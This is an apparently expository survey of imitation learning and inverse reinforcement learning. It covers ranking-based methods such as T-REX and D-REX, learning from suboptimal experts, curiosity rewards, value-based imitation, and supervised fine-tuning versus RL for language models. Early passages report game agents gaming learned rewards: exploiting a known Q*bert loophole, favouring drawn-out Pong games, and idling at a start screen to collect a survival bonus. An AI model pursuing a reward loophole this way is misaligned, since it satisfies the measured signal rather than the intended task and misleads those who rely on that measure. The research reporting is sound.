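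The simple survival reward beat the best demonstration in three of the seven games. In those games, part of the gain may come from staying alive, which usually leads to more points. Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence for D-REX, because an agent can survive there indefinitely without doing anything, and the survival reward scored almost nothing.

The huge Q*bert scores don't seem to come from inferring the expert's goal. The T-REX policy scored repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge, which none of the demonstrations showed, and the D-REX policy exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. In Pong, T-REX learned to favour long games with no clear winner.

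T-REX also worked with some human data. When Brown and colleagues gave it correctly ranked games played by novices, it outperformed the best human game in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman. When online workers ranked the original demonstrations, putting between 63% and 88% of pairs in the right order, T-REX outperformed the demonstrator in five of eight games.

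Rankings can also take very little effort to produce. In one test, the researchers ranked the runs an agent made during training by date, assuming that later runs were better. On the simulated robots, this mostly worked about as well as the true ranking.

### When is more noise not worse?

D-REX assumes that the expert does better than random behaviour and that performance falls steadily as noise increases. This can fail in the courier example. If the robot chooses at random at both the depot and the bend, it takes the shortcut in 50% of runs, delivers by the main road in 25% and ends in the ditch in 25%. If the shortcut is worth −5, it averages −1 and the assumption holds. If the shortcut is worth 10, it averages 6.5, which is more than the driver earns, so D-REX ranks the behaviours in reverse order.

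The noisy runs look the same in both cases because the robot doesn't see rewards. D-REX therefore learns the same reward in both and ranks the main-road delivery highest, so the robot stays on the road and earns 6. The robot outperforms the driver either way, because noise also makes the ditch more common. But D-REX treats the shortcut as bad without any evidence of its value.

Noise can expose occasional mistakes but is less useful for habitual ones. If an expert always makes the same mistake, the clone makes it most reliably without noise, so D-REX may treat the mistake as a sign of quality.

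Brown and colleagues support the assumption with a calculation that treats the states as independent and allows one best action in each. If the clone chooses that action with probability β and there are many actions, the expected number of wrong actions in T steps is

T × (1 − β(1 − ε))

where ε is the noise level. With β = 0.8 and 100 steps, this gives 20 wrong actions without noise, 60 at a noise level of 0.5 and 100 when every action is random. The formula counts wrong actions and ignores how much each one costs. A second result allows for compounding errors, but it gives only an upper limit on the loss. It shows that noise could make performance worse, not that it must.

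In their measurements, performance fell almost steadily as noise increased, with exceptions near zero. In Breakout, the player has to launch a new ball after losing one, and a clone that always acts the same way in the same state may never do so. A little noise leads it to launch the ball. The researchers therefore used 2% as the lowest noise level for Atari.

They also added a few recordings of an agent doing nothing and ranked them last. Without these, the learned reward often gave a small bonus for staying alive, and the agent sometimes sat at the start screen to collect it. As they acknowledge, this adds some knowledge about the task, since doing nothing might be the best choice in a dangerous environment.

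### How good does the learned reward have to be?

The D-REX paper also gives a sufficient condition for outperforming the average demonstration:

J(optimal) − J(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖ / (1 − γ)

Here ‖ε‖ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and ε_Φ is the largest difference between the learner and the optimal policy in any feature expectation. The right-hand side is an upper limit on how far the learner falls short of the optimum. If the expert falls short by more than this limit, the learner outperforms the expert.

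With γ = 0.99 and a reward error of 0.01, the second term is 2. If rewards go up to 1, returns go up to 100, so the expert's return has to fall short of the optimum by at least 2% of the maximum return, and by more if ε_Φ isn't zero. With a reward error of 0.1, the second term is 20. It is easier to outperform a poor expert.

The term ε_Φ makes the condition stricter than necessary. Two policies can be equally good and still have very different feature expectations, so ε_Φ can be large even if the learned reward is perfect. If the learner finds the best policy for its learned reward, a standard argument removes this term. Replacing the true reward with the learned one changes any policy's return by at most ‖ε‖/(1 − γ). This error can affect both the learner's policy and the optimal one, so the learner's return is at most 2‖ε‖/(1 − γ) below optimal.

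The remaining term is the hard part, because the error has to be small in every state, including states that no run visited. The courier's robot, for example, must know roughly what the shortcut is worth. The theorem specifies how accurate the reward must be but provides no method for achieving that accuracy.

Brown and colleagues argue that rankings help because each random comparison rules out about half of the remaining wrong rewards. At that rate, seven comparisons would rule out 99% of them. This assumes that the comparisons are random and give the learner different information, which the researchers say isn't feasible in practice. For example, a thousand comparisons between main-road deliveries and runs into the ditch would all rule out the same rewards.

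The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the shortcut is worth 10, D-REX's reward for it is badly wrong and the condition fails, but the robot still outperforms the driver by avoiding the ditch.

### Experts who fall short by a known amount

A learner can also use information about how far each expert is from optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that observes one optimal expert and several others, and knows an upper limit on how far each of the others falls short of optimal performance. One example in the paper is a racing team with professional drivers, test drivers and young talents.

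This information makes the feasible reward set smaller. Suppose the best courier always takes the main road, worth 6, and a colleague always takes the ring road. The best courier's runs show only that the ring road is worth no more than 6. If the robot also knows that the colleague's route is worth at most 3 less than the best courier's, it can infer that the ring road is worth at least 3, which is useful if the main road closes.

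The other experts help most if they behave differently from the optimal one but perform almost as well. A colleague who drives exactly like the best courier adds no information, and neither does one whose known limit on suboptimality is so high that any behaviour would satisfy it. Poiani and colleagues also show that estimating the feasible set from samples is statistically harder with the additional experts. Since one expert is optimal by assumption, a learner can use the result to handle new situations but not to outperform the best expert.

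*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, May 2026) drops the assumption that the expert is optimal. Its method keeps only the rewards under which every expert's shortfall is within the bound declared for that expert.

Suppose the bend is treated on its own, the rewards for the delivery and the ditch add up to 1, and the driver is declared to earn within 0.1 of the best policy. A reward of 1 for the delivery and 0 for the ditch satisfies this bound, because the driver earns 0.9 and the best policy earns 1. If the two rewards were swapped, the driver would earn 0.1 and fall 0.9 short, so the robot can rule that reward out. The ditch's reward could still exceed the delivery's by up to 0.11.

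Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees for such sets. One applies when some mixture of the experts is close to the optimal policy. Under every remaining reward, the optimal policy then falls short of the best return by at most

‖d(mixture) − d(optimal)‖ + ε

where the first term adds up the absolute differences in occupancy and ε is the mixture's average bound. For the driver at the bend, this gives 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which is safe but well above the true figure of 0.11.

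The other guarantee can hold even if no expert is close to optimal. Together, the experts must cover enough that every seriously wrong reward would make at least one of them further from optimal than their bound allows. The bounds also have to be tight, because an expert who might be arbitrarily bad doesn't rule out any reward.

The researchers tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that work as shortcuts. Each expert knew how to use only one portal. The researchers measured how far the optimal policy fell short under the learned reward, so zero is best. This shortfall fell from 0.389 with one expert to 0.043 with all 20. With maximum-entropy inverse RL, which fits one reward to the combined data, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

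A small test on a language model used five experts who could each use one of five arithmetic tools. The learned scores were higher for a fully correct answer than for a nearly correct one in 70% of comparisons on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy.

Both tests measure the quality of the learned reward rather than the return of a policy trained on it. This matters because a constant reward always satisfies the bounds, yet is no more useful than a zero reward. To avoid such rewards, the method chooses the reward that puts the experts furthest ahead of a baseline policy. This requires knowing or assuming that the baseline is worse than the experts.

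### Can fitting or ranking get the reward backwards?

Kim and colleagues also construct cases where the older approaches fail. The case for maximum entropy has two actions, one good expert who nearly always takes the better one, and many bad experts who always take the worse one. The bad experts' declared bound is so loose that it rules out no reward, so they have no effect on the feasible set. Maximum entropy still counts their choices as evidence of what is good, and with enough of them it assigns the worse action a higher reward. By the formula in the proof, if the good expert is modelled as five times as sensitive to reward as the bad ones, 13 bad experts can be enough to put the worse action ahead by half the reward scale.

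The failure depends on the model treating the bad experts as at least slightly inclined towards higher rewards. If the model treated them as acting at random, their data would have no influence, however many of them were added.

The argument against rankings is weaker. It rests on an example with one good expert, two mediocre ones and one bad one. The ranking method uses three comparisons, which place the good expert and each mediocre expert above the bad one. Because the rewards must add up to 1 and two of the three comparisons favour the mediocre experts' usual action, the method assigns all the reward to that action.

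But the data leave out comparisons between the good expert and the mediocre ones, while the feasible-set method is given the information that the good expert is optimal. When the two missing comparisons are added, the same ranking method gives all the reward to the best action. The example is a good reason to compare the best runs with the mediocre ones as well as the worst, but it doesn't show that a complete ranking would fail.

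A weakness of the feasible-set method is that someone has to supply the bounds, and a bound that is too small can rule out the true reward. For example, assuming that the courier's driver is within 1 point of optimal rules out any reward under which the driver missed a shortcut worth 10. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring validation performance, but this requires another way to measure performance.

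### Rewarding the learner for trying new things

Another approach gives the learner a bonus for leaving the demonstrated path. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, add up three rewards:

- an imitation reward for behaviour that a classifier can't tell from the expert's
- a curiosity reward for transitions that a model trained on the demonstrations predicts badly
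- an exploration bonus for states unlike those the learner has recently visited

The method, called ILDE, was tested on six Atari games with very little data. Each demonstration covered only the first tenth of the time until the expert lost a life. The table shows the learner's average score as a multiple of the expert's, and the number of games in which the learner beat the expert.

| Rewards used | Average score relative to the expert | Games won against the expert |
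|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.37 | 1 of 6 |
| Imitation and exploration | 0.64 | 2 of 6 |
| Imitation and curiosity | 3.50 | 4 of 6 |
| Curiosity and exploration | 4.71 | 5 of 6 |
| Curiosity only | 4.87 | 5 of 6 |
| All three | 5.33 | 6 of 6 |

Most of the gain comes from curiosity. Removing it reduces the average from 5.33 to 0.64, while removing the imitation reward reduces it only to 4.71. The demonstrations still matter to some extent, because they determine what counts as new. Scores also vary widely between training runs. In StarGunner, the full method averaged 25,361 and the expert 22,495, but the standard deviation across ten training runs was 38,557.

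In simulated robot tasks, the improvement over earlier methods was smaller. On a two-legged walker, for example, the full method scored 998 and curiosity alone scored 997. Zhao and colleagues suggest that curiosity suits games better because seeking novelty is more closely tied to scoring well in them. One limitation they list is that the method assumes the task itself rewards novelty. They also say the gains don't come only from extrapolating what the expert intended.

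Their theorem shows that a theoretical version of the algorithm approaches the best policy for the combination of imitation and curiosity. It doesn't prove that this policy outperforms the expert under the true reward, which is a conjecture.

A large enough curiosity reward makes the shortcut attractive to the courier's robot because no recording shows it. D-REX keeps the robot off the shortcut because only noisy runs use it. Both methods use the same recordings but rest on opposite assumptions about unfamiliar behaviour. With curiosity, the robot scores 10 points if the shortcut is good and −5 if it crosses the garden, while with D-REX it scores 6 in both cases.

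### What each method needs besides the demonstrations

The table leaves out access to the environment or a model of it, which most of these methods also need to optimise a policy.

| Method | Extra knowledge or assumption | When it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Syed and Schapire | Whether each feature is good or bad | A sign is wrong, or a feature is good only up to a point |
| Bareinboim and colleagues | A causal diagram and parametric knowledge of the reward | The diagram or the assumed form of the reward is wrong |
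| T-REX | A ranking of the runs | The trend in the ranking doesn't continue beyond the runs |
| D-REX | More noise makes the expert's behaviour worse | Random actions lead to something better, or the expert has bad habits |
| Poiani and colleagues | Which expert is optimal, and the most that each of the others loses | The supposedly optimal expert isn't optimal, or a limit is too low |
| Kim and colleagues | The most that each expert loses, and a baseline policy that is worse | A bound is too low, or the bounds are too loose to rule much out |
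| Zhao and colleagues | New situations tend to be rewarding | The task punishes unfamiliar behaviour |

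## Learning the expert's values instead of its actions

Some knowledge of the reward can also help with the more modest aim of matching an expert that the learner can't copy. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for log-loss cloning assumes that the learner's class of policies includes the expert's policy. This assumption fails when a small network has to copy a large one. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human driver at a junction who responds to hand gestures that an autonomous car can't recognise. According to Viano and colleagues, Rohatgi and colleagues showed in 2025 that errors can then compound again. But the learner only has to match the expert's return, which can be possible without copying every action.

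### Arbitrary choices are hard to copy

Suppose a driver comes to a junction with two equally good roads and a dead end. A billboard there shows ten squares, each black or white, and the driver chooses between the good roads by applying a private rule to the pattern. A clone has to learn the driver's choice for each of the 1,024 possible patterns. The driver's value function is much simpler, because the two good roads are worth the same and the dead end is worth nothing, whatever the billboard shows.

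Viano and colleagues consider experts who choose each good action for half of the patterns. They prove that with n squares, any finite class of policies containing all these experts has at least 2^(2^n − n − 1) members, which is 2^1013 for ten squares. A family of value functions with only two adjustable numbers is enough for all these experts.

The experts in this proof are also suboptimal. At a second step they always take an action worth 1/2, although another is worth 1. The expert's value function also covers actions the expert doesn't take, so a learner that knew the function could choose the better action and outperform the expert. In general, by the performance difference lemma, a policy that always takes the action with the highest value under this function does at least as well as the expert.

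But the learner knows only that the right function is in a given class. In this example, the class also includes a function under which every action at the second step is worthless, and the expert's choices don't rule that function out. So the guarantees below are about matching the expert.

### Problems with one step

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study single-step problems, such as answering a question, that may have many correct answers but require the learner to give only one. They assume that the learner has a list, R, of candidate rewards, each a rule for marking answers, and that R contains the true reward. They assume nothing about how the expert chooses among correct answers.

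If the expert is always correct, this is a weaker assumption than having a list of policies that contains the expert's. Any list of policies can be turned into an equally short list of rewards by replacing each policy with a reward that gives 1 to every answer the policy might produce and 0 to the rest. But a short list of rewards can't always be turned into a short list of policies. If a reward accepts two answers to each of 100 questions, 2^100 policies are always right, even counting only deterministic ones.

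This conversion works only if the expert is optimal. The courier's driver ends in the ditch in 10% of runs, so the converted reward function would reward driving into the ditch. A learner that treated all rewarded actions alike would leave the road half the time and earn 3, compared with the driver's 5.4.

Maximum likelihood can fail even when the list of rewards is short and the expert is always correct. The result depends on which policies the learner considers, and Joshi and colleagues examine two natural choices.

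The first set contains every policy that is always correct under some candidate reward. Suppose one candidate accepts only "no" as the answer to any question, and the other accepts both "yes" and "no". If the stricter candidate is the true one, every recorded answer is "no", which fits both. A best-fitting policy repeats "no" on the recorded questions but may answer "yes" to all the others, because the likelihood depends only on the recorded ones. For any size of dataset, there are problems where almost all questions are new and such a policy is almost always wrong. A network that favours simple functions would probably answer "no" throughout, but that preference comes from the network, not the likelihood.

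The second choice is to give each candidate reward its own policy, which picks uniformly at random among the answers that reward accepts. Suppose there is one question and the expert always gives answer A. The true reward accepts A and 100 other answers, while a false one accepts A and 99 wrong answers. The policy for the true reward gives A with probability 1/101, and the policy for the false one gives it with probability 1/100. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the false reward, whose policy is wrong 99% of the time, and its likelihood advantage grows with more data.

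Joshi and colleagues propose a different learner, related to Syed and Schapire's game:

1. Give every candidate reward a weight of 1.
2. For each new question, choose the answer accepted by candidates with the largest total weight.
3. Look at the expert's answer and discard every candidate that rejects it.
4. Double the weight of each remaining candidate that rejects the learner's own answer.

In both examples, this learner gives an answer that all the candidates accept, so it is right.

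Step 4 works even though the learner never finds out whether its own answer was correct. The learner's answer had at least as much support as the expert's, so step 4 adds no more weight than step 3 removes, and the total weight never rises above its starting value, |R|. The true reward always survives step 3, and its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which can't exceed |R|, so M is at most log₂|R|. With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, while a plain majority vote among the surviving candidates can make nearly 500,000.

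For questions drawn at random, the final policy picks a random stage of training and answers as the learner would have at that stage. With m examples from an optimal expert, its expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

(16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ)) / m

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates, 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, this is 2.8 percentage points.

If the expert makes mistakes, the learner can't discard a reward because of one answer, so it makes smaller changes to the weights. It may need on the order of 1/ε² examples, instead of 1/ε, to get within ε of the expert. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) proves that a learner that gives one answer can't avoid the 1/ε² rate in general, but a learner can avoid it if it may give two answers and only the better one counts.

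Their example has two possible answers, and the expert gives the right one slightly more than half the time, say 52%. To get within one percentage point of the expert, a learner allowed only one answer must learn which answer is more common, which takes thousands of examples. A learner allowed two answers can give both without seeing any examples, and so outperforms the expert on this measure. This is useful only if someone can then tell which answer is right, for instance by running a program to test it.

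### From rewards to values

In a one-step problem, the reward for an action is its entire value. With more steps, a simple class of rewards may not be enough for efficient learning. Suppose a robot knows that a delivery is worth 6, but it may start from any of 1,000 depots. Each depot has two unmarked exits, and only one leads to the customer. The reward doesn't identify the right exit, so the robot has to watch the driver or try an exit at almost every depot. Viano and colleagues prove that the rounds of interaction needed can grow in proportion to the number of states, even with two steps, a known reward and a learner that can query the expert.

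The expert's value function supplies the missing information, which is the return that follows from taking each exit. Viano and colleagues therefore assume that the learner has a class of functions, F, that contains the expert's value function. Their algorithm, OVI, queries the expert for actions in states the learner reaches, but receives no rewards or values.

By the performance difference lemma, the learner's loss is the total amount by which the expert's value function prefers the expert's actions to the learner's, in the states the learner reaches. The learner doesn't know which function in F is the right one, so it looks for a policy that loses little under all of them. It does this one step of the task at a time:

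1. Run the policy already chosen for the earlier steps, record the states it reaches at the current step, and ask the expert for an action in each.
2. Start with a policy that picks actions at random.
3. Find the function in F under which the expert's answers beat the current policy by the most.
4. Shift the policy towards the actions that this function rates highly, and repeat from step 3 for a fixed number of rounds.
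5. Average the policies from all the rounds, keep the result for this step of the task, and move on to the next.

The order matters because the states at one step depend only on the policy for earlier steps. Once that policy is fixed, the learner can keep changing its actions at the current step without making the sample of states out of date.

Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the number of expert queries needed to get within ε of the expert's return is at most of order

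H⁵ B⁴ log(A) log(|F|/δ) / ε⁴

where B is the largest possible return and A the number of actions. Neither the number of states nor the complexity of the expert's policy appears. The other factors are large, though. With ten steps, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, H⁵/ε⁴ is already a billion. A variant called OVI+ replaces this factor with H³/ε², or 100,000, for expert queries, but its bound on the number of practice runs still grows as H⁵/ε⁴. These are upper limits, and the algorithm may need far fewer queries in practice.

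### Why recordings are not enough

Suppose now that at each of the 1,000 depots, one exit leads to an old bridge and the other to a new one, and which exit is which varies by depot. Each bridge ends at a fork where only one turn leads to the customer. The driver always uses the old bridge but knows the right turn after either one, so the two exits have the same value. Only the right turn after the new bridge is unknown, so a class of two value functions covers both possibilities.

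A robot with only recordings has to guess which exit to take at a depot it has never seen. Half the time it reaches the new bridge, where it has to guess again, so it misses a quarter of these deliveries. To avoid this, it needs recordings from nearly every depot. A robot that can ask the driver needs to do so only once, at the end of the new bridge.

Viano and colleagues prove that this problem affects every offline method. They construct two-step problems with a class of two value functions where any offline method needs on the order of X/ε recorded runs in the worst case, where X is the number of states. The logarithm of the number of possible expert policies is also of order X, so cloning has no advantage here.

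Many value-based methods can fail even with one depot and unlimited recordings. A method that calculates its policy only from action values must use two equally valued exits equally often, even though every recorded run takes the old bridge. Half the time it therefore reaches the new bridge, where it has to guess the turn. Viano and colleagues construct two three-state problems and show that any such method loses at least a quarter of the largest possible return in one of them. A clone would avoid this loss by copying the exit in the recordings.

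The simplicity of the value function therefore has a drawback. A learner that ignores the expert's arbitrary choices can match the expert's return without visiting the same states, so it may reach states that the recordings don't cover. OVI can query the expert in those states, but an offline learner has only the recordings.

The table shows when a simple class is enough for efficient learning. Learning is efficient here if the amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the size of the class and not with the number of states.

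| The learner's class contains | Recordings only | Queries to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward, one step | enough | enough |
| The true reward, several steps | not enough | not enough |
| The expert's value function, several steps | not enough | enough |
| The expert's policy | enough | enough |

The third row has an exception. SPOIL, an offline value-based algorithm, can succeed if the expert is optimal and its recordings cover the states that the learner's possible policies would visit. If those policies visit no state more than C times as often as the expert does, the bound on the number of recordings grows with C⁴, so it is 10,000 times as large at C = 10 as at C = 1. In the example, the driver would have to use the new bridge fairly often. Viano and colleagues don't consider this coverage easy to get in practice.

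### Small networks learning from a larger one

Viano and colleagues tested these ideas on four standard simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. The expert was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. The learners also had two hidden layers, with 2 to 64 units in each. In the main comparison, the offline methods learned from ten expert runs, while the interactive methods had the expert label ten of their own runs. The researchers repeated each experiment 50 times.

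With 64 units, cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks, but both got worse as the networks shrank. OVI did best across the range of sizes and still performed well with only two units per layer. The reason for its advantage seems to vary by task. The value-based methods clearly outperformed those that copy actions in balancing the pole and swinging up a two-part arm. The two interactive methods, OVI and DAgger, did best in landing the spacecraft and swinging up a pendulum.

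This fits the theory, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers didn't measure whether the small networks could represent the expert's value function. They also used an approximate version of OVI that learns one policy for all steps, and it worked better with a mixture of the expert's and the learner's states.

A separate test on an artificial problem shows the mechanism more directly. OVI closed the gap to the expert's return much faster than DAgger, even though its runs became no more like the expert's. DAgger's runs gradually became more like the expert's, which took longer because the expert had made many arbitrary choices.

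### Inverse RL when the expert is out of reach

Sometimes the learner can't query the expert but can practise in the environment. Inverse RL then has to find a good policy among those the learner can carry out, and the difficulty may be computation rather than data. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe STILE, which picks the policy whose occupancy looks closest to the expert's. If the dynamics are known, its loss is at most proportional to the smallest distance from the expert's occupancy that any available policy could achieve, plus an error that shrinks with more demonstrations. But STILE has to compare every pair of policies, which means about 500 billion comparisons for a million policies.

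Without further assumptions, no method can always avoid such a search. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a theorem by Jia and colleagues (2024) showing that, in some problems, either the number of expert queries or the number of trials in the environment has to grow as 2^H, where H is the number of steps. With 30 steps, that is about a billion. The theorem holds even if the expert reveals the values of actions. The result for OVI is consistent with it because OVI starts with a small class of functions that contains the expert's value function.

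The extra assumption that Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose is *reward-agnostic policy completeness*. It requires the learner's class to contain good enough improvements on any policy in it, even if it can't copy the expert. For a current policy π and a candidate reward r, let A(s, a) be the gain from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The completeness error is

E[ max over a of A(s, a) ] − max over π′ in the class of E[ A(s, π′(s)) ]

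where both averages are over the expert's states. The first term is the best improvement possible if the learner could choose freely in every state, and the second is the best its class allows. The largest difference for any π in the class and any candidate r is ε_Π. It can be small even if the learner can't take the expert's actions, as long as it has others that are nearly as good.

Their algorithm, GUITAR, alternates between updating the reward and practising from chosen starting states, as FILTER does. With unlimited demonstrations and practice that starts in the expert's states, they prove that

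J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ H ε_Π + H² ε + H √(log|R| / n)

Here ε is the error left by each round of policy optimisation and n is the number of rounds. More computation can reduce the last two terms but not the first.

The first term looks linear in the horizon, but ε_Π can itself grow with H, because A adds up rewards over the remaining steps. Suppose a robot has no good alternative to the expert's action in 1% of the expert's states, in a task with 100 steps. If each failure loses two steps of reward, ε_Π is 0.02 and the first term is 2 steps. If each failure loses 50 steps of reward, the first term is 50 steps. Misspecified inverse RL therefore avoids compounding error only if the learner has reasonable alternatives where it can't follow the expert. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues acknowledge that their condition doesn't account for whether any policy can recover from a mistake.

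The expert's states may also be the wrong ones to practise from. A humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to get that far by itself. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore recommend that the learner also practise from states that the best policy available to it would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, but recordings of a similar robot, even one that performs imperfectly, may cover many of the same states.

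They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze where a barrier blocked the expert's route. GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved the maze, while FILTER, which started practice in the expert's states, failed. In other tasks, the learner's limbs differed in length from the expert's, so it couldn't start in the expert's states. GUITAR learned faster than standard inverse RL there, and cloning did poorly. In these experiments, however, GUITAR's starting states came from an optimal policy for the learner's own body and maze. The results show how useful good starting states can be, but a learner would rarely have such a policy in practice.

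## Language models: demonstrations and learned rewards

A large language model is first trained to imitate the people who wrote its training text. The state is the text so far, the action is the next *token* (a word or part of one), and pretraining maximises the likelihood of the tokens people wrote. *Supervised fine-tuning*, or SFT, continues in the same way on a smaller set of demonstrations, such as good answers to questions, so it is behaviour cloning with the log loss. The dynamics are trivial, because each action adds a token to the text, but the model lacks a measure of which texts are good.

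Reinforcement learning (RL) provides this by scoring answers that the model writes. The score can come from a *reward model*, a network trained with the same formula as T-REX on people's comparisons of answers, or from a check, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem matches the known solution. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to one question and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the right ones more likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

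### Why does a reward model help?

Suppose a company has 10,000 pairs of summaries and knows which one people preferred in each pair. It can train a language model on these choices directly (*offline*), or fit a reward model to them and then use RL (*online*). In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that online training usually works better, which is odd because both methods start from the same data. Fitting a reward model can lose information from that data but can't add any. The language model's own samples add no new human judgements either, because the reward model labels them.

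Under idealised conditions, fitting a policy directly to comparisons gives the same result as fitting a reward model to them and then running RL. Every policy is soft-optimal for the reward given by its own log-probabilities, as in the link between cloning and inverse RL. If the reward models considered are exactly these rewards, the one that best fits the comparisons is given by the log-probabilities of the policy that best fits them. RL on that reward then recovers the same policy, however many comparisons there are.

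To see where practice departs from this, Swamy and colleagues trained small language models to summarise posts. Offline, they used DPO, a method that makes the preferred summary more likely relative to the rejected one. Online, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons from the same starting model, used the policy to generate 25 summaries of each post, and applied DPO to the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online method's win rate was 10–12 percentage points higher across different amounts of data. A round of online training also improved a model already trained offline on the same comparisons.

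They examined five possible explanations before proposing their own:

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it as the whole story |
|---|---|
| The model's own samples are valuable in themselves | Their labels come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons |
| Online training keeps the model closer to its starting point | Both methods used the same penalty for moving away, and the gap remained |
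| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped |
| Reward models can make use of more varied data | Online training still helped when all the summaries came from one model |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar text | They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar text, which needs explaining too |

Their explanation is a *generation–verification gap*, meaning that checking an answer is simpler to learn than producing one. In a maze, a few successful and unsuccessful runs can teach a learner that reaching the exit is good, but a policy needs the right turn in every square. Online training learns a simple reward from the comparisons, then computes a policy from it. In effect, it searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline training searches among all policies.

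This is the old argument for inverse RL, except that the reward models here were as large as the policies. The explanation therefore relies on neural networks needing fewer examples to learn simple functions, even when they could represent complicated ones. A policy's scores for the next token also correspond to action values, which sum up everything that might follow, so learning the policy directly means learning the results of planning as well as the goal.

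On this account, online training should lose its advantage when checking an output is no simpler than producing it. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. With two-word summaries, the advantage fell to about one point. They then replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a score that essentially counts the words a summary shares, in order, with one human-written summary. Checking a summary by this score requires knowing the human one, and anyone who knows it can write it out. Online training gave no improvement on this score. A further round of offline training did, so the model had not reached its limit.

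These are good tests because their results could have contradicted the account, but they don't completely isolate the gap. Two-word summaries may also differ less in quality, which leaves less to gain by choosing among 25 of them. The account also predicts that the advantage disappears with unlimited data, but the experiments used too little data to show this.

The puzzle arises only when the reward and the policy are learned from the same data. A program that checks a calculation or a proof provides new information about every attempt, including attempts unlike anything in the demonstrations. A learner with such a checker can discover that an undemonstrated answer is right, whereas the courier's robot had no way to check the shortcut.

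### Does SFT memorise and RL generalise?

The best-known comparison of the two methods is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, then tested it on versions with different rules or a different appearance. In the card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. SFT and RL started from the same model, which had already received some SFT, and used equal amounts of computation.

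| Change after training | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Direction words, streets described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Direction words, streets shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Colour of the card suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Different cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

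SFT made the model worse in every row and RL made it better, though only by three or four points when the card values changed. RL also needed some SFT first, because without it the model's answers were too disorganised to earn rewards, and every RL run failed. But after too much SFT, RL couldn't restore performance under the new rules.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They suspected that SFT models ignored the instructions because these had never changed during training. To test this, they gave a model new names for the moves. It solved 93% of the puzzles when they scored it by the old names, but none when they scored it by the new ones. So the model had learned to solve the puzzles, but also to ignore the instructions.

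They then varied the instructions during training and added written reasoning to the demonstrations. These are some of the results for a Qwen model:

| Training | Sokoban, moves renamed as numbers | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, new values | Cards, five instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 0% | 19% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT, varied instructions | 89% | 9% | 7% | 1% |
| SFT, varied instructions and reasoning | 98% | 40% | 89% | 29% |
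| RL after brief SFT | 69% | 10% | 80% | 22% |

Varied instructions solved the problem of renamed moves, and reasoning helped with harder puzzles. But the reasoning came from a separate expert model that had first learned each task through RL, and the researchers kept only its correct answers. The result shows that a clone can generalise well when it has a good expert to copy.

The length of training also affects generalisation. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 maths problems with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model showed the usual pattern of better maths and little or no gain elsewhere. Performance on other subjects often fell before recovering. After eight passes, the model's score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming test and from 44.1% to 63.3%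 on a science test. Even training on reasoning about a simple arithmetic game raised both scores, which suggests that habits such as checking and backtracking carry over. Training on poor-quality maths solutions cut the programming score to 20.4%, and weaker models tended to copy the length of the reasoning without gaining its benefits.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons gave RL more data. In their setup, RL used eight answers per question, while SFT normally used one. With one answer each, SFT matched RL in maths but fell behind on general reasoning. SFT caught up when it was given as many answers as RL had used, about 138,000 including wrong ones. It did slightly better than RL when 10% of the answers came from a larger model and the rest from the RL-trained model. The SFT model thus outperformed one of the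 two experts it imitated, but the comparison doesn't show whether it also outperformed the larger one.

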